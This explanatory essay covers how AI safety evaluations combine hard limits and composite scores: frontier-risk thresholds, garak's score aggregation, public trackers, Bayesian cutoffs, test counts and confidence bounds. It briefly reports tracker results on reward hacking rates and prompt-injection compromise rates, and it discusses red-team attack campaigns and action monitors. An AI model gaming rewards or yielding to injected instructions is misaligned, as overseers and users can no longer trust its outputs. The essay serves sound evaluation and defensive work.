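OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require stronger safeguards, and its threshold for cybersecurity is a level called Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra was at this level, and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

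Good results on other hazards don't offset such a finding. But when a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards rather than blocking the release, so Critical is not a hard limit in the sense used here. Evidence that the safeguards work can therefore compensate for evidence that the model is dangerous, although OpenAI doesn't add up numbers to decide this.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and makes a separate finding on each. People make these findings using test scores as evidence, as they did in the CB-2 decision on Claude Opus 5.

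METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template in which companies fill in their own limits, uses a stricter version. A model counts as below the "pre-hazard" thresholds only if it scores below the limit on every listed benchmark. METR recommends setting these limits well below human expert performance, so that a model exceeds them before it becomes dangerous.

Separate thresholds cover only the hazards someone has chosen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, found in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers' frameworks include only selected risks and that their thresholds vary. Thresholds also change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

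Some evidence doesn't fit into any formula, but a developer can include it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as test results, expert opinion or records from real use. A safety case can include both a composite score and separate limits, and it shows which claims depend on which others. The developer still has to decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

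### Public scores and trackers

The open-source tool garak attacks a language model in many ways and records how often the model withstands each attack. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how it reduces a whole run to one number between 1 and 5, where higher is safer:

1. For each test, garak gives one grade from 1 to 5 for the pass rate and another for how that rate compares with other models' rates. It keeps the lower grade.
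2. It groups the tests into tiers by importance and ignores all but the top two tiers.
3. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of those tiers.
4. It averages the two means, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2, and rounds to one decimal place.

Because garak keeps the lower grade, a model with a poor pass rate gets a poor grade even if its competitors are worse. This avoids a problem with Pal's jailbreak composite, which gave 100 to the best of twelve models regardless of how often attacks succeeded. The harmonic mean also limits how much a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, but doesn't prevent it, as three invented cases show.

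| Tier 1 grades | Tier 2 grades | Tier 1 harmonic mean | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on all ten tests | 4 on all | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 5 on nine tests, 1 on one | 5 on all | 3.57 | 4.0 |
| 5 on 49 tests, 1 on one | 5 on all | 4.63 | 4.8 |

A model with the worst possible grade on an important test can tie with a model that does fairly well on everything. If the tier has 50 tests, the model with the worst grade scores clearly higher. Garak's documentation warns that relying on the score instead of the full report is a security risk, "without exceptions". It also says that scores are comparable only within the same version and configuration, and that newer versions will probably give lower scores. If a company required a score of 4.0 for release, its standard would therefore probably get stricter with each update, even if the required score stayed the same.

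Other public tests show results side by side. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. Its leaderboard ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and gives their over-refusal scores in brackets. A model that refused everything would rank first, although readers would see its high over-refusal score. Excluding models above an over-refusal limit before ranking the rest would prevent this.

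Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker covering 17 benchmarks. The news site iAfrica reports the tracker's results benchmark by benchmark and mentions no overall score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. On prompt injection, two other Google models did best. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

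The tracker also covers excessive token use and ideological bias. To publish a total score, Gray Swan would have to decide how much wasted computation is as bad as one successful attack, and no test can determine that. With separate results, a company that wants an agent to read untrusted email can look mainly at prompt injection.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) produces a total, but it grades nine companies, not their models. Its 37 indicators cover six domains and include whistleblower protection, military contracts and support for regulation. Only four measure how models perform on safety benchmarks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assigned the grades.

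Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives it only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, but better grades in other areas offset this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, so a company shouldn't use them to choose between two models. In early December 2026, the summer edition, the index's fourth, was still the newest one listed among the institute's recent projects.

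### Using a score and limits together

A combined procedure starts with hard limits on the few behaviours that good results on other indicators cannot make acceptable, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. The evaluator sets these limits by asking what level would be intolerable.

The evaluator then computes a learned score from all the indicators to detect weak evidence spread across them. The score should include indicators with hard limits, because a reading just below a limit is still some evidence of danger. The score needs a monotonicity constraint, or equal weights if there are too few labelled failures to fit the score.

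A model fails if it breaches any limit or if its score is too high. This prevents the problem seen in Zabolotnii's coding-agent study, where good scores cancelled breaches and the weighted sum with published settings allowed most of the faults. The evaluator also publishes every reading, whether the model passes or fails, so customers can check the behaviours that matter for their use.

Using two rules creates more opportunities for false alarms, so each has to be stricter than it would be alone. In the five-indicator example, suppose the evaluator accepts a 1% false-alarm rate and gives half of it to each rule:

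- The sum may flag 0.5% of safe models, so its threshold rises from 5.20 to 5.76. It then detects 37% of spread failures, in which all five indicators shift by 1.
- The five separate limits may together flag 0.5%, so each rises from 2.88 to 3.09. They then detect 47% of concentrated failures, in which one indicator shifts by 3.

The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed 1%, and will be slightly lower because some safe models trigger both rules. Other splits are possible too.

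| False-alarm allowance for the sum | Allowance for the limits | Spread failures detected, at least | Concentrated failures detected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 46% | 16% |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 43% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 26% | 52% |
| None | 1% | 14% | 55% |

Moving a fifth of the allowance from the sum to the limits more than doubles the detection of concentrated failures and lowers the detection of spread failures by only three points. Adding a second rule sacrifices little detection because few safe models have readings near the thresholds. Halving a rule's allowance raises the sum's threshold by a quarter of its standard deviation, and each separate limit by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

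The figures for mixed splits are minimums because they include only detections by the rule better suited to each failure. With an equal split, adding the failures that only the other rule catches raises the detection rates to about 38% and 49%. The pair also does well on failures between the two extremes. When two indicators shift by 2, it detects about 36% of failures, compared with 30% for the sum alone and 35% for the limits alone.

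These results assume independent indicators. If the correlation between any two indicators is 0.5, the sum alone detects only 15% of spread failures, so an evaluator with many similar tests should probably give more of the allowance to the limits. The mean of the two likelihood ratios would detect slightly more failures on average than the pair does. But the pair is easier to explain, and an evaluator can set its thresholds using only data on safe models.

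### Setting the cutoff from costs

The 1% false-alarm rate in these examples is arbitrary. An evaluator who can estimate how likely a model is to be unsafe, and how serious each kind of mistake would be, can calculate the cutoff instead.

Let *O* be the odds that the model is unsafe before testing. By Bayes' rule, the odds after testing are *O* × *L*(*x*), where *L*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio. Releasing an unsafe model costs *C*ₘ, and blocking a safe one costs *C*_b. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

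P(unsafe | *x*) × *C*ₘ > P(safe | *x*) × *C*_b.

Dividing both sides by P(safe | *x*) turns the probabilities into odds, so the evaluator should block the model when

*L*(*x*) > *C*_b / (*O* × *C*ₘ).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same cutoff. The table shows this cutoff applied to the five-indicator example, assuming every failure is spread across all the indicators. Under this assumption, the log likelihood ratio is the total minus 2.5.

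| Chance the model is unsafe, before testing | Cost of releasing an unsafe model, relative to blocking a safe one | Block if the total exceeds | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.1 | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.4 | 14% | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 87% |
| 1% | 10 | 4.8 | 1.6% | 54% |

All these rules flag more than 1% of safe models. The 1% rule blocks a model only when its total exceeds 5.20, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 15. If 10% of models are unsafe, that cutoff is right only if releasing an unsafe model is about 0.6 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Few people would consider releasing a dangerous model the less bad error, so an evaluator who picks a low false-alarm rate out of habit may be far too lenient.

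Flagging 48% of safe models can be acceptable if an alarm leads only to another month of testing, not a cancelled release, because each false alarm then does fairly little harm. A monitor that checks single actions needs a different threshold. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and missing it is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the monitor should block only when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 100.

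Nobody knows what share of new models is unsafe, and estimates of the harm from a wrong decision will differ too. An evaluator can still repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values. The uncertainty matters only if the decision changes within that range, in which case more testing is probably worthwhile.

### How many tests a rare harm requires

The same formula shows how many tests an evaluator needs before a result without any harmful outputs justifies a release. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which causes harm at a rate *p* per test, with an acceptable model, which does so half as often. With *n* independent tests and no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

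*L* = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

If the two kinds of model are equally likely before testing, and releasing an unsafe one is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the ratio must fall to 0.01. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, each clean test multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so it takes 915 clean tests to reach 0.01.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Harm rate of the acceptable model | Clean tests needed |
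|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 items, which is enough only for the first row.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If an acceptable model never caused harm, 459 clean tests would be enough at a rate of 1 in 100. If the evaluator believed from the start that only 1% of models were unsafe, two clean tests would be enough. An optimistic starting assumption can replace nearly all of the testing, so an evaluator should publish it with the result.

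Requiring no harmful outputs would also reject most acceptable models. In 915 tests, an acceptable model with a harm rate of 1 in 200 would produce about 4.6 harmful outputs on average and have only a 1% chance of producing none. The 915 tests are therefore enough only to interpret a clean result. A rule that allowed some harmful outputs, while limiting the chances of approving an unacceptable model and rejecting an acceptable one to 5% each, would require about 3,100 tests.

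Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a benchmark has groups of ten related prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 to get the effective number. The evaluator would then need about 1,740 prompts instead of 915. Even many clean results are weak evidence about real use if users' requests are very different from the test prompts.

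Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer tests. Suppose an expert's whole attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and three independent failures reduce the odds by a factor of 729. The campaign is informative because the two success rates are far apart. If it also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the evaluator would need twelve independent failures to reduce the odds by a factor of 100.

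These success rates are invented. To estimate the real ones, an evaluator has to run the campaign against both a model known to be dangerous and one known to be acceptable. Kaur argues that developers often build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often attacks on those models succeed.

### Two-level thresholds and confidence bounds

With a single threshold, models scoring just above and just below it get very different decisions, even when the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes two thresholds for each indicator when a company decides whether to use an AI system. The outer threshold is the worst level the company will accept. The stricter inner threshold is the level at which it can use the system widely without extra controls. If a result falls between the two, the company may use the system with enhanced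 review or for a narrower purpose, but must commit to a date for reaching the inner threshold.

The company compares the thresholds with the worse end of a confidence interval, not with the measured rate. In a bank's trial of AI-drafted credit memos, the outer threshold for unsupported statements was 10% and the inner one was 5%. If reviewers found that 3% of statements were unsupported, the company would compare both thresholds with the upper end of the confidence interval around that 3%.

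| Unsupported statements found | Upper end of the 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 33 | 15% | Don't use, or test more |
| 3 of 100 | 8.5% | Use with extra controls |
| 15 of 500 | 4.9% | Use widely |

This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use the system. The company can't make approval easier by testing less, which it could do if only the measured rate counted. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level.

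EnterpriseVal uses a weighted score only to rank systems, and Ali and colleagues say it should never replace the thresholds. In the bank's trial, changing the weights reversed the order of two systems. With equal weights, Llama 4 scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. With more weight on accurate citations and on avoiding unsupported statements, Gemini led by 2.62 to 2.37. The researchers recommend fixing the weights before seeing any results.

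The trial also shows how a threshold can let a trivial difference change a decision. Gemini found 80% of the policy requirements that a memo had to meet, but the inner threshold required more than 80%, so the rule allowed Gemini only with extra controls. The trial didn't record sample sizes, so nobody can tell whether Gemini's true rate was above or below the threshold. Writing the thresholds down did expose a mistake by the company, which had set the inner threshold for irrelevant text at 55% and the outer one at 50%, the wrong way round.

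### Many hard limits can block safe models

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a system to pass every threshold rejects more systems as thresholds are added. Confidence bounds make this worse, because a safe model can fail a limit by chance in a small test.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% on each of ten independent indicators, and the limit on each is 5%. If each indicator is tested 500 times and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 5%, the model can fail at most 15 tests per indicator. It passes each limit about 95% of the time, but it passes all ten only about 60% of the time, even though its true failure rate is well below every limit.

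More testing solves this problem. With 1,000 tests per indicator, the model is allowed up to 36 failures on each and passes all ten limits more than 99% of the time. More testing doesn't help if a limit is stricter than the harm justifies or if a faulty judge counts harmless answers as failures. Letting developers repeat a failed test until the model passes would also reduce false alarms, but it would give unsafe models the same extra chances.

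Ali and colleagues recommend setting thresholds only for indicators tied to a material harm. The other indicators can still contribute to a score, where one slightly bad reading won't block a model. They predict that companies using strict thresholds will later reverse fewer approvals than companies using a weighted average of the same indicators, but will require extra controls for more of the systems they approve. They haven't yet tested this prediction.
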